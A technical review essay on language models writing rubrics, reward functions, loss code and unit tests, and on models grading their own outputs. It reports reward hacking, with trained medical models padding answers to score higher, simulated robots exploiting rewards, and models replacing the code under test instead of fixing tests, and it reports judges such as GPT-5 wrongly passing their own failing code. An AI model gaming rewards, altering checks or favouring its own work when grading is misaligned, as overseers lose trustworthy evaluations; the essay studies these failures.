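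A small experiment helps show whether errors come from the rubrics or the judge. On 100 randomly chosen pairs, human judges picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. With Gemini as the judge, the figures were 83% and 54%. Replacing the human judges with Gemini therefore lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points, while replacing the human rubrics lowered it by about 30. Only two people judged the pairs, but the difference is large and suggests that a better judge would not make up for the flaws in these rubrics.

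### How much of the gap is real

The share of unmatched criteria is the least convincing of these results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call it a hallucination rate, but a useful criterion counts as a hallucination if it is missing from a short human list. Much of the figure also comes from the length of the lists. The OpenRubrics-style prompt they tested writes about 15 criteria per request. If the human list has five, and each matches a different generated criterion, the other ten (67%) will go unmatched however sensible they are, and the reported figure for this prompt is 73%. The matching rule also rejects a criterion that is noticeably broader than the human one.

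The model-written criteria did less badly on a separate rating of how necessary each criterion was. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented criteria, to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The low recall is harder to excuse, because the 15-criterion lists missed about half of what the annotators wanted, even though a longer list should make it easier to include.

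The choice of pairs clearly affects the accuracy figures, because a judge needs less help when the better answer is easier to spot. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on three broader benchmarks of human preference, where it averaged 87.0% without any rubric. Human rubrics could add at most 13 points there, so we shouldn't expect a gap of 25 points on everyday requests. But when the same judge wrote its own rubrics for those benchmarks, its average fell to 78.5%. Sun and colleagues think the generic criteria replaced a sound overall impression with something cruder.

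The human rubrics and the human labels may also share assumptions, which is harder to rule out. The annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, so they couldn't simply describe the winner, but they may have had the same habits and conventions as the people who labelled the pairs. Safety is the clearest case, because when a model should refuse depends partly on policy. A rubric that states the policy gives the judge information that isn't in the request, and some of the gain on safety may come from that. This would make the human rubrics less of a gold standard, but a generated rubric that omits the policy is still a bad objective for a developer who wants a model to follow it.

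Sun and colleagues also reran the main comparison on RubricBench. GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with the human ones, a gap of 24.1 points. Self-written rubrics compared less favorably with using no rubric than they had in the original study. GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. A separate group of five judges averaged 57.4% without rubrics and 57.3% with their own. On safety, self-written rubrics scored around 50%, well above the original range. Because there were so few safety pairs, and the models and prompts differed between the studies, the original study's lower safety scores probably shouldn't be given much weight.

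### Closing the gap with human preferences

Sun and colleagues go on to close the gap almost completely, though with considerable help from human preferences. They argue that models fail because they describe good answers in general, when a rubric has to separate two answers of similar quality. Their method builds one large bank of criteria from pairs of better and worse answers, then learns which criteria matter for which requests. To compare answers $r_a$ and $r_b$ to a request $x$, it calculates

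$$F(x,r_a,r_b)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,r_a,r_b)$$

Here $z_i$ is positive if the judge prefers $r_a$ on criterion $i$ and negative if it prefers $r_b$, $w_i$ is the criterion's overall weight, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to the request. A positive total favours $r_a$. Training adjusts the weights and relevances so that the total favours the answer that people preferred. New criteria come from the pairs that the method still gets wrong or gets right only narrowly. A model also writes plausible but worse answers to these requests, to expose distinctions that the bank doesn't yet cover. The method's name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the hardest examples.

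With six criteria from the bank for each request, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8%, 0.3 points below its result with human rubrics. The bank also worked with four judges that were not used to build it, which scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

However, the method learned from about 36,600 preference pairs in HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset that is also one of RubricBench's sources. Sun and colleagues removed examples whose text overlapped with their test benchmarks, but the method could still have learned the preferences of HelpSteer3's labellers. The weights matter most, since accuracy dropped to 64.3% when Sun and colleagues kept the same choice of criteria but weighted them equally. That is only about five points above self-written rubrics. A model can apparently propose many of the right criteria, but this method needed thousands of human choices to learn how much each should count.

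The learned criteria and the human rubrics also mostly fail on different pairs. Only one of them is right on 26.8% of pairs, and both are wrong on 3.7%. In one case, a user wants a short, polite email, but the human rubric rewards a longer reply that raises unrequested topics. In another, a user asks for help polishing a self-introduction, but the learned criteria favour a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text. The learned criteria were right on 152 of the 194 pairs that the human rubrics got wrong, so ambiguity in people's preferences probably explains only a small part of the 85% ceiling.

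### Revising against sample answers

Rubricon, from October 2026, tries to improve rubrics without preference labels. It samples answers from a strong model and a weak one, and checks them against each criterion. If 80% of the strong model's answers pass a criterion and 30% of the weak model's do, the criterion has an "edge" of 0.5. From five draft rubrics, the method keeps the one with the highest average edge, then looks for gaps in it. For example, a model writes an answer that meets every existing criterion, and a separate reviewer, who sees only the request and the answer, lists what the answer lacks. Finally, the method removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that an evasive or weak answer could pass.

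Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' answers with the finished rubrics and compared the order with the one expert rubrics gave. Averaged over four benchmarks, the rank correlation rose from 0.36 for a first draft to 0.41 after one round of revision and 0.43 after two. Revision can therefore help when it uses evidence from sample answers, even though it did nothing on RubricBench. Still, 0.43 is far from agreement, and on some of the benchmarks the method also had expert reasoning or expert answers to work from.

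On RubricBench, the six methods that Tkachenko and colleagues compared scored between 52% and 60%. They counted only pairs where the two answers' scores differed by more than 0.1, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but there is no sign in them that the gap has closed. Rubricon scored highest, at 59.8%, and a coding agent that was free to write rubrics in any way scored 59.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

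Using the edge is cheaper than collecting human preferences, but it works only if the stronger model's answers are better in the ways that matter. On the savings question, a strong model might confidently assume an interest rate while a weak one asks for it. A criterion that rewards asking would then have a negative edge, and the method could delete it. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics. They expect this to take far less time than writing rubrics from scratch.

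## Turning the criteria into a computable score

A model has to turn its list of criteria into a number before it can use them to rank two answers. The four common kinds of score have different requirements and fail in different ways.

| Form of score | What it needs | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted checklist | Criteria, weights and a verdict on each criterion | Easy criteria make up for a vital one that the answer missed |
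| One overall judgement | A judge that can weigh everything at once | The mark doesn't show what the judge counted |
| Reward or loss code | Quantities that a program can read, and a way to compare versions of the code | The code pays for a shortcut |
| Generated tests | A program to run and correct expected results | Wrong expected results reject good programs and accept bad ones |

### Weighted checklists

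Most rubric rewards are weighted sums. If $v_i$ is the judge's 1-or-0 verdict on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the score is

$$s(x,y)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\,v_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum of the positive weights gives a perfect reply a score of 1. Criteria for things to avoid have negative weights, and clipping stops penalties from taking the score below 0.

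Suppose a patient has missed a dose of a blood thinner and asks a model what to do. The rubric has five criteria for the reply: it should tell the patient not to double the next dose (weight 5), say when to call a doctor (3), explain the drug's purpose (2), use plain words (2) and have a suitable tone (1). The weights add up to 13.

A polished reply explains the drug, says when to call a doctor, and is clear and kind, but it leaves out the warning against doubling a dose. It scores (3 + 2 + 2 + 1)/13 = 8/13, or about 0.62. A blunt reply gives the warning and says when to call a doctor, but it is full of jargon and doesn't explain the drug. It scores (5 + 3)/13, which is also 8/13. The blunt reply is safer because it warns against a double dose of a blood thinner, which can cause bleeding.

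The checklist also can't distinguish a reply that omits the warning from one that advises the patient to double the dose, since both fail the same criterion. Adding a sixth criterion, "tells the patient to double the dose", with a weight of −5 would lower the dangerous reply's score to 3/13, but the polished reply would still tie with the blunt one.

Different weights can break the tie. If the warning had a weight above 8, every reply that included it would outscore every reply that didn't, because the other four weights add up to 8. On a rubric with thirty criteria, though, the vital one would need to outweigh the other 29 combined, and the score would then depend little on the others.

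A must-pass rule is more direct. It multiplies the score by the verdicts on a set $M$ of vital criteria:

$$s_{\text{must}}(x,y)=s(x,y)\prod_{i\in M} v_i(x,y)$$

With the warning as the only member of $M$, the polished reply scores 0 and the blunt one still scores 8/13. But the judge's mistakes can distort the score more. If the judge overlooks the warning in a perfect reply, the weighted sum falls to 8/13, but the must-pass score falls to 0. With ten must-pass criteria and a judge that gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, a perfect reply would score 0 about 40% of the time. The rule therefore works best with a few criteria that are easy to check.

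### When criteria compensate for one another

During training, a model can learn to collect points from easy criteria instead of the difficult one that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the damage. The researchers trained small Qwen models on medical questions, with a weighted checklist as the reward, and graded the models' answers on two sets of criteria from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' 34 consensus criteria, which weren't used in training.

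Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its replies became about four times as long. It answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters that failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

The researchers found the incentive before training the model, by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they paraphrased an answer. A model could therefore omit the most important advice, mention one more medical term and still get a higher reward.

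Grouping criteria can weaken this incentive. In the missed-dose example, the warning and the advice on calling a doctor could form one group worth 8 points, and the other three criteria could form another worth 5. A reply earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. The polished reply then scores 5/13 and the blunt one 8/13. However, a reply that meets everything except the tone criterion also scores 8/13, compared with 12/13 under the weighted sum. The must-pass rule seems better for this rubric.

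Grouping also changes what training pays for. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model meets criterion $i$, and $W_k$ the total weight of group $k$. If the model meets each criterion independently, the expected score rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[s]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_{\ell} W_{\ell}}\prod_{j\in I_k,\;j\neq i}p_j$$

where $I_k$ is the group that contains criterion $i$. Suppose the model gives the warning 20% of the time and the advice on calling a doctor 90% of the time. Under the weighted sum, the rates are 5/13 (0.38) for the warning and 3/13 (0.23) for the doctor advice. With the two in one group, the warning's rate rises to 0.55 and the other falls to 0.12, so training pushes harder on the part that is usually missing.

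Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording raised appropriateness after training from 26.0 to 34.9. The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and names a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. It reached 36.8, with slightly better coverage than the weighted sum. Cutting the length of replies by 42% barely helped (27.1), and tripling the weights of critical criteria did not help (25.3). A penalty for drifting from the starting model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

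These results support the idea that adding up separate criteria causes some of the damage, but grouping recovered only about a third of the loss. Even ProRubric stayed far below the untrained model's 54.1, though according to the paper, the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the detailed requirements. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, which leaves an incentive to write more, and its replies averaged 9,800 characters against the untrained model's 3,000.

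Both measures use DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Its agreement with physicians' labels was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so it is a reasonable stand-in, though it did worst on complex responses. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine (on a smaller set of prompts), 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

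### One overall judgement

A judge can instead read the whole checklist and give the reply a single mark. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this implicit aggregation, a term from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which compared it with the weighted sum. On the medical questions, a judge that gave one mark from 1 to 10 produced a model with an appropriateness score of 36.7, almost the same as ProRubric's, and nobody had to group or rewrite the criteria.

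A capable judge reading a reply about the missed dose can treat the warning as more important than the tone, regardless of the weights assigned to them. It can also penalise a fault that no criterion covers, such as correct advice that is impossible to find in a long reply.

But a mark of 7 out of 10 doesn't show whether the judge noticed that the warning was missing. A checklist at least records a verdict on the warning, which a person can check. Overall marks also helped less in science, where the criteria require specific steps such as deriving a threshold energy. There, giving one mark for the whole list or grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The paper's explanation is that a long list of demanding criteria overloads the judge, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

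Coarse scores can give a model little to learn from during training. In one variant, the researchers merged the medical rubric into a single pass-or-fail description. In about two thirds of the batches of replies to the same question, every reply then received the same reward.

### Reward code: Eureka

A judge isn't always necessary. In a robot simulator, positions, speeds and angles are already numbers, so a model can write a program that turns them into a reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 do this for 29 simulated tasks. The system works in rounds:

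1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, without the existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. The simulator trains a separate policy on each reward function that runs.
3. A separate measure, the fitness function $F$, scores each trained policy on the task, and the system keeps the reward function behind the best one.
4. The system summarises how $F$ and each part of the winning reward changed during training. GPT-4 uses the summary to write the next 16 versions.

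Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidate rewards. In symbols, the aim is to find

$$R^*\in\arg\max_R\;F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that results from training with reward $R$ in environment $M$. The policy learns from $R$, but the designer cares about $F$. For example, $F$ may count only whether a robot hand has turned a cup, while $R$ also gives early attempts partial credit for reaching it.

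The system relies heavily on steps 2 and 3. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of systems like Eureka, reproduces one round on a button-pressing task. The model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed the code checks. A robot trained with the best one pressed the button in 89% of attempts, while a robot trained with the worst never pressed it. It took training runs and an outside measure to find out which reward function was good.

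Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert human ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In their detailed results, Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the reported 83% seems to include ties. Removing the training summaries lowered the average score on the first benchmark by 28.6%.

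People can read reward code, but its labels may mislead them. The paper prints a reward for turning an object to a target position, which includes a "penalty" for spinning too fast:

$$\text{penalty}=e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}\quad\text{when }\omega>0.5$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of rotation. Just above the threshold, the penalty is close to 1. At twice the threshold, it has fallen to 0.08. As printed, the code penalises a slightly fast spin much more than a very fast one, which is presumably the opposite of what a reader would expect from the name. Since the search compares rewards only by $F$, a strange term like this can survive if the resulting robot does well.

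The benchmarks' designers supplied $F$. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) therefore objects that Eureka can refine a reward but can't define good performance for itself. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, argue that hand-written rewards are becoming obsolete, and say that Eureka generates human-level rewards "from language descriptions alone". This leaves out $F$, which Eureka needed to choose which of its 400 rewards to keep. They have only proposed the five experiments that would test their thesis.

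Ma and colleagues acknowledge that $F$ may not match what people want. To teach a simulated humanoid to run, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments. The resulting humanoid ran slightly slower than the one trained on the best automatic reward, but its gait looked safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 people who watched videos of both preferred it.

Eureka also produced better results when it started from a human reward, even a poor one. The paper suggests that people know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. Language models seemed to have the same weakness when writing rubrics, but Eureka could tune its weights without human choices because it had a simulator and $F$.

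### Who ranks the rewards now

Most of Eureka's successors still depend on the benchmark's own score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists twelve methods that revise rewards after training a policy. In the paper's implementations, eight of them rank their candidates by the benchmark's score. Of the other four, CARD shows the score to the model but doesn't use it for ranking, Text2Reward relies on human comments, a method for the racing game Gran Turismo uses a model's preferences, and RDA has a vision-language model rate frames from a video of the robot.

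The researchers tested six published methods with the same training budget. REvolve did best overall, and the rest performed similarly. They also tested 30 design choices, of which only four clearly helped. One was to use the version of the policy from the point in training where its own reward peaked.

The researchers combined a few simple design choices into a new method, ERA-U, which does not use the benchmark score while it searches for a reward. It ranked above at least five of the six published methods, including Eureka. This is good evidence that a model's judgement of a video can replace a benchmark score on some tasks. The researchers did use the benchmark score on four tasks to decide which design choices to include, but the ranking held when they left those tasks out.

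A video doesn't always show whether a robot has succeeded, because a viewer can't see things like how hard it is pressing on someone's arm. Two of the paper's authors watched recordings and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark scores on Meta-World, a set of tasks whose results a viewer can see, such as pressing buttons and opening drawers. The correlation was only 0.36 on Assistax, where robots help patients, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench.

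The benchmark scores were unreliable too, which limits any search that uses them to choose the best reward. On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that earned similar rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place. On Assistax, one policy scored well for scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. There were only two raters, but that much force is reason enough to reject the Assistax policy.

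If a model supplies that measure, its misunderstandings enter the search as well, as GPT-4's reading of "open" did in the drawer experiment.

### Loss code: DiscoPOP

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to improve on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies where one is preferred. The result, DiscoPOP, is a rare case in which a model wrote the formula that updates another model's weights, and not just a rubric.

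For each pair, let $\rho$ measure how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one. It is 0 at the start and positive when the model has moved in the right direction. DPO uses the loss

$$f_{\text{DPO}}(\beta\rho)=\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The loss always falls as $\rho$ rises. GPT-4 saw several known losses with their results and proposed a new one in code. After a quick check that the code ran, Lu and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model, scored the model on a set of conversation questions called MT-Bench, and gave the score back to GPT-4. They repeated this for about 100 losses.

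The loss that they named DiscoPOP blends DPO's formula with an exponential:

$$f(\beta\rho)=\big(1-\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})+\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\,e^{-\beta\rho}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is 0.05. The loss is about 0.85 at the starting point, $\beta\rho=0$, but rises to 0.88 at $\beta\rho=0.05$ and falls to 0.81 at $-0.05$. A small step from the start towards the preferred reply therefore raises the loss, and a small step towards the rejected one lowers it. Lu and colleagues noticed this irregularity and suggest that it might help training by adding some randomness.

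The search used only $\beta=0.05$, and the loss it found can fail at other values. When the researchers trained a model to write positive film reviews with $\beta=0.01$, it got stuck writing mostly negative ones. They suspect it was caught in the loss's dip on the wrong side of zero. With $\beta$ at 2.5 or more, training collapsed. A person designing a loss by hand would probably have rejected this one on sight, which could count for or against searching by trial and error.

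DiscoPOP's gains over DPO were modest. It scored 7.92 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 7.89 for DPO. The loss that scored highest in the search got 7.98 but did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of questions not used in the search. The model trained with that loss beat GPT-4's answers 10.7% of the time, against 11.2% for DPO. DiscoPOP's figure was 13.2%, with a margin of error of about one point. After a correction for length, however, DiscoPOP was level with an existing model trained with DPO (14.8% against 14.7%), and on summaries DPO was slightly ahead on most measures. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP from the candidates partly because it did well on these extra tests, so the tests weren't a fully independent check.

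GPT-4 proposed the new formulas and also did most of the grading used to judge them. It graded MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and the summaries, while a separate classifier graded the film reviews. Sakana AI, the company behind the project, calls the idea "LLM²" and hopes that models will eventually improve themselves in an open-ended loop. But the preference pairs in the training data, rather than GPT-4, defined a good reply, and a new formula only changed how strongly the model should respond to each pair.

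Later projects mostly moved to tasks with clearer measures. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DiscoPOP tuned its loss directly on the final task. Its own method tunes a loss on simulated robots, then transfers it to language models. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) has a model rewrite the whole learning rule and bans standard mechanisms to encourage new ones. The resulting algorithms were competitive on common control benchmarks, but only after further tuning. *RLDiscover* (2026) also evolves learning rules, including their losses, and reports that some of the evolved rules completed tasks where the original algorithm failed.

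All of these systems select code by training something with it and measuring the result. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) notes that such searches usually assume a well-defined evaluator outside the model. Game scores and simulated robots provide one, but the museum curator has no such evaluator for a sense of mystery.

### Generated tests

When the task is to write a program, a model can also write tests for it. Running the tests shows exactly which ones the program passes, but the model may have written the wrong expected result for a test.

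Suppose a user asks for a function that counts the days from one date to another, including both. From 1 March to 3 March, the answer is 3. If a model overlooks "including both", its code will return 2, and a test based on the same misreading will check for 2. The faulty program will therefore pass the test, and a correct program would fail it.

A useful test needs an input that exposes the fault and the correct expected output for that input. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) measures these separately, as attack rate and output accuracy. A test with a revealing input but the wrong expected output can do more harm than no test, because a model that revises its code until the test passes will break a working program.

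The verdicts also have to be combined into a score. The share of tests passed is another weighted sum, so a program can fail on the one input that matters and still score 90%. Requiring every test to pass avoids this, but then one wrong test makes every correct program fail. If each of five tests independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a correct program has only a 59% chance of passing them all.

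Language models often write incorrect tests. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) ran tests from three models against the reference programs of HumanEval, a coding benchmark. It found 151 errors, and tests from all three models included wrong expected results. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about 40% to 50% of generated tests were usable. The rest failed or didn't compile. Sometimes, instead of repairing a test, a model replaced part of the program under test with new code, so the test no longer checked the original code.

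*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how often tests miss a fault. The researchers had five models solve programming tasks, kept only the wrong solutions, and then had the models write tests. A test counted as detecting the fault if the wrong program failed it and the correct program passed. Tests caught about 25% of the faults when a model wrote them from the task description alone, and about 14% when it wrote them after the faulty code in the same conversation.

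Every model detected fewer bugs when the prompt included the faulty program as well as the description, with detection falling by 9 to 18 percentage points compared with the description alone. The models did hardly better with both than with the code alone, which suggests that they took the program as a guide to what it *should* do. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes a test that asserts the buggy behavior.

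The rates are low partly because the study used subtle faults. Konstantinou and colleagues excluded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, and for each task they kept the one that failed the fewest. The models were also fairly small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Everyday bugs and stronger models might give higher figures, but the comparison between 14% and 25% should be less sensitive to these choices, since both sets of tests were run on the same faults.

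Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 7,789 tests when it checked and revised them with the code in view, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Nearly all the test suites ran more than 90% of the lines of code, so that common measure of thoroughness was of little use in predicting whether they would catch a mistake. Tests written from the description were often less likely to trigger the faulty behaviour, yet they detected more faults, probably because their expected results were more often right. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 papers, also names correct expected results as a central unsolved problem.

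Writing the tests first, in a fresh conversation, is an easy improvement. The tests still aren't independent of the code, because the same model can misread "including both" when writing each, and this may explain some of the 75% of faults that the tests missed. Adding steps after the model has seen the code is less promising. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* describes a case where a model first wrote down what the faulty function should do, and that description led to a test that caught the bug. But when Konstantinou and colleagues had models summarise the code before testing it, the tests caught no more faults on average than when the models saw the code directly.

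## Letting the model grade its own outputs

A judge can misapply correct criteria, as RubricBench's judges did with some of the human rubrics. A model grading its own answer may be too generous, but it can also get the grade wrong for more ordinary reasons.

Suppose a criterion requires exactly five artefacts, a reply lists four, and the judge passes it. The judge may have miscounted, a random error that could just as easily have failed a good reply. It may be lenient and pass most failing replies, whoever wrote them. Or it may show self-preference, passing its own reply when it would have failed the same mistake in another model's. Repeating the judgement and averaging helps with random error, and leniency does limited harm if it raises every score by the same amount, but self-preference can change which answer wins.

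High marks for its own answers don't prove that a judge is biased. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that the other models' answers may simply be worse. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore look only at failures. Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of model $G$'s failures that judge $J$ wrongly passes. Their ratio is

$$\text{ratio}(J)=\frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S_J|}\sum_{G\in S_J}O(J,G)}$$

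where $S_J$ is the set of models from other families. A judge that passes 40% of everyone's failures is very lenient, but its ratio is 1. If it passes 40% of its own failures and 20% of the others', its ratio is 2. Random slips affect both halves of the fraction, so with enough cases they roughly cancel out.

### Self-preference on objective criteria

Pombal and colleagues had twelve models answer the same prompts and judge their own and one another's answers. They used two benchmarks where a program can check the answers. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". From LiveCodeBench, they took 177 programming problems and treated each of 5,685 unit tests as a criterion. The judge had to say whether a program passed the test, and running the test showed whether the judge was right. The table shows six of the judges on LiveCodeBench.

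| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 27B is lenient but shows no self-preference. Qwen 3 235B rarely passes a failing program, whoever wrote it, so its low accuracy must come from failing correct ones. Eight of the twelve judges had a self-preference ratio clearly above 1. On IFEval, eleven had a ratio above 1, but most were so close to 1 that only two were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval was 1.47, based on just seven wrong passes among 32 failures.

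GPT-5 can be 97% accurate and still have a ratio of 20 because very few of its verdicts concern its own failures. Only 337 of its roughly 70,000 verdicts were on tests that its own programs had failed. It wrongly passed 128 of those, more than a third, but catching them all would have raised its accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The ratio is also high because GPT-5 is so good at spotting other models' failures, and it still passes a smaller share of its own failures than Llama 4 Maverick does. But the 97% figure would mislead anyone who relied on it to let GPT-5 check its own code.

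GPT-5 may pass more of its own failures because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. Its programs passed 94% of the tests, and the few they failed may involve subtle faults. Pombal and colleagues checked this by looking only at tests that both GPT-5's program and a rival's had failed. GPT-5 passed its own failures about 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and about 12 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. The margins of error are wide (3 to 13 and 6 to 39), but both are well above 1, the ratio that would mean equal treatment.

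Pombal and colleagues also grouped programs by how often the twelve judges were right about them. In two of the harder groups, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14, but GPT-oss-120B's fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in one and 2.0 in the other, both with margins of error that include 1. They conclude that differences in ability don't fully explain self-preference. That seems right for GPT-5, but difficulty may explain much of GPT-oss-120B's ratio.

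### Self-preference on medical advice

No program can check whether a reply to a patient is clear or suitably cautious, so for HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judge models, one from each model family, as the reference. GPT-5 favored its own replies, with a self-preference ratio of 1.54, where 1 means no preference. Several judges showed no self-preference, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-oss-120B. Both Llama models were harder on their own replies than on other models', with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80.

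To see how much this matters for a benchmark, the researchers compared each judge's scores with the committee's, after subtracting the judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100, GPT-5 by 4.6, and no other judge by more than three. Four or five points can easily change which frontier model ranks first.

The 10.9-point figure for Gemma 3 4B probably overstates its self-preference. Four judges from the Llama and Qwen families also overrated Gemma's replies, by 3 to 5 points, so some of that figure is an error that unrelated models share. GPT-5's 4.6 points are uncertain because the committee can be wrong, and GPT-5 may have recognized merits in its own replies that the committee missed. But the committee included GPT-oss-120B, which may share GPT-5's preferences, and without it GPT-5's ratio rises to 1.67.

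Self-judgement raised the odds of an overly generous verdict by a further 8% on criteria that deduct points. The odds roughly doubled in conversations about emergency referrals, which is worrying because a missed referral can do serious harm.

### Recognition, quality or difficulty

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) introduced the idea that models favour their own work because they recognise it. In its experiments, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then chose between their own summary and someone else's without being told which was which. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

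The researchers also labelled each summary with its author, then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary falsely labelled as theirs, but there was no clear effect on the other set. Panickssery and colleagues cautioned that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Pombal and colleagues later found a similar pattern on LiveCodeBench. For nine open-weight judges, the combined ratio was 1.88 on programs the judge identified as its own and 0.72 on those it didn't.

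A competing explanation is that strong models prefer their own answers because those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked, using cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time, so most of its preference for itself was justified. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

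Even the 86% might not be self-preference. A model that gets a problem wrong is probably a poor judge of that problem, and might fall for anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a test that tells the two apart. They kept the problem and the better answer, but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. For each problem $x$, they measured

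$$q_{\text{own}}(x)-q_{\text{sub}}(x)$$

where $q_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the better one, and $q_{\text{sub}}$ is the probability that it votes for the substitute over that same better answer. If the average difference is zero, the judge is equally likely to fall for either wrong answer and shows no self-preference.

In their version of the maths test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54%, 20 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. Some self-preference therefore remained, though the result comes from only 20 problems. Across reruns of four earlier studies, the substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

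The 89.6% is less damning than it sounds, because the raw measure counts every vote a judge casts for its own wrong answer. A judge that flipped a coin would show 50% self-preference, and any sensible baseline would remove most of that. Pombal and colleagues' ratio already includes a baseline, and their comparison on tests that both programs failed is close to Roytburg and colleagues' substitution. GPT-5's self-preference on code therefore looks real.

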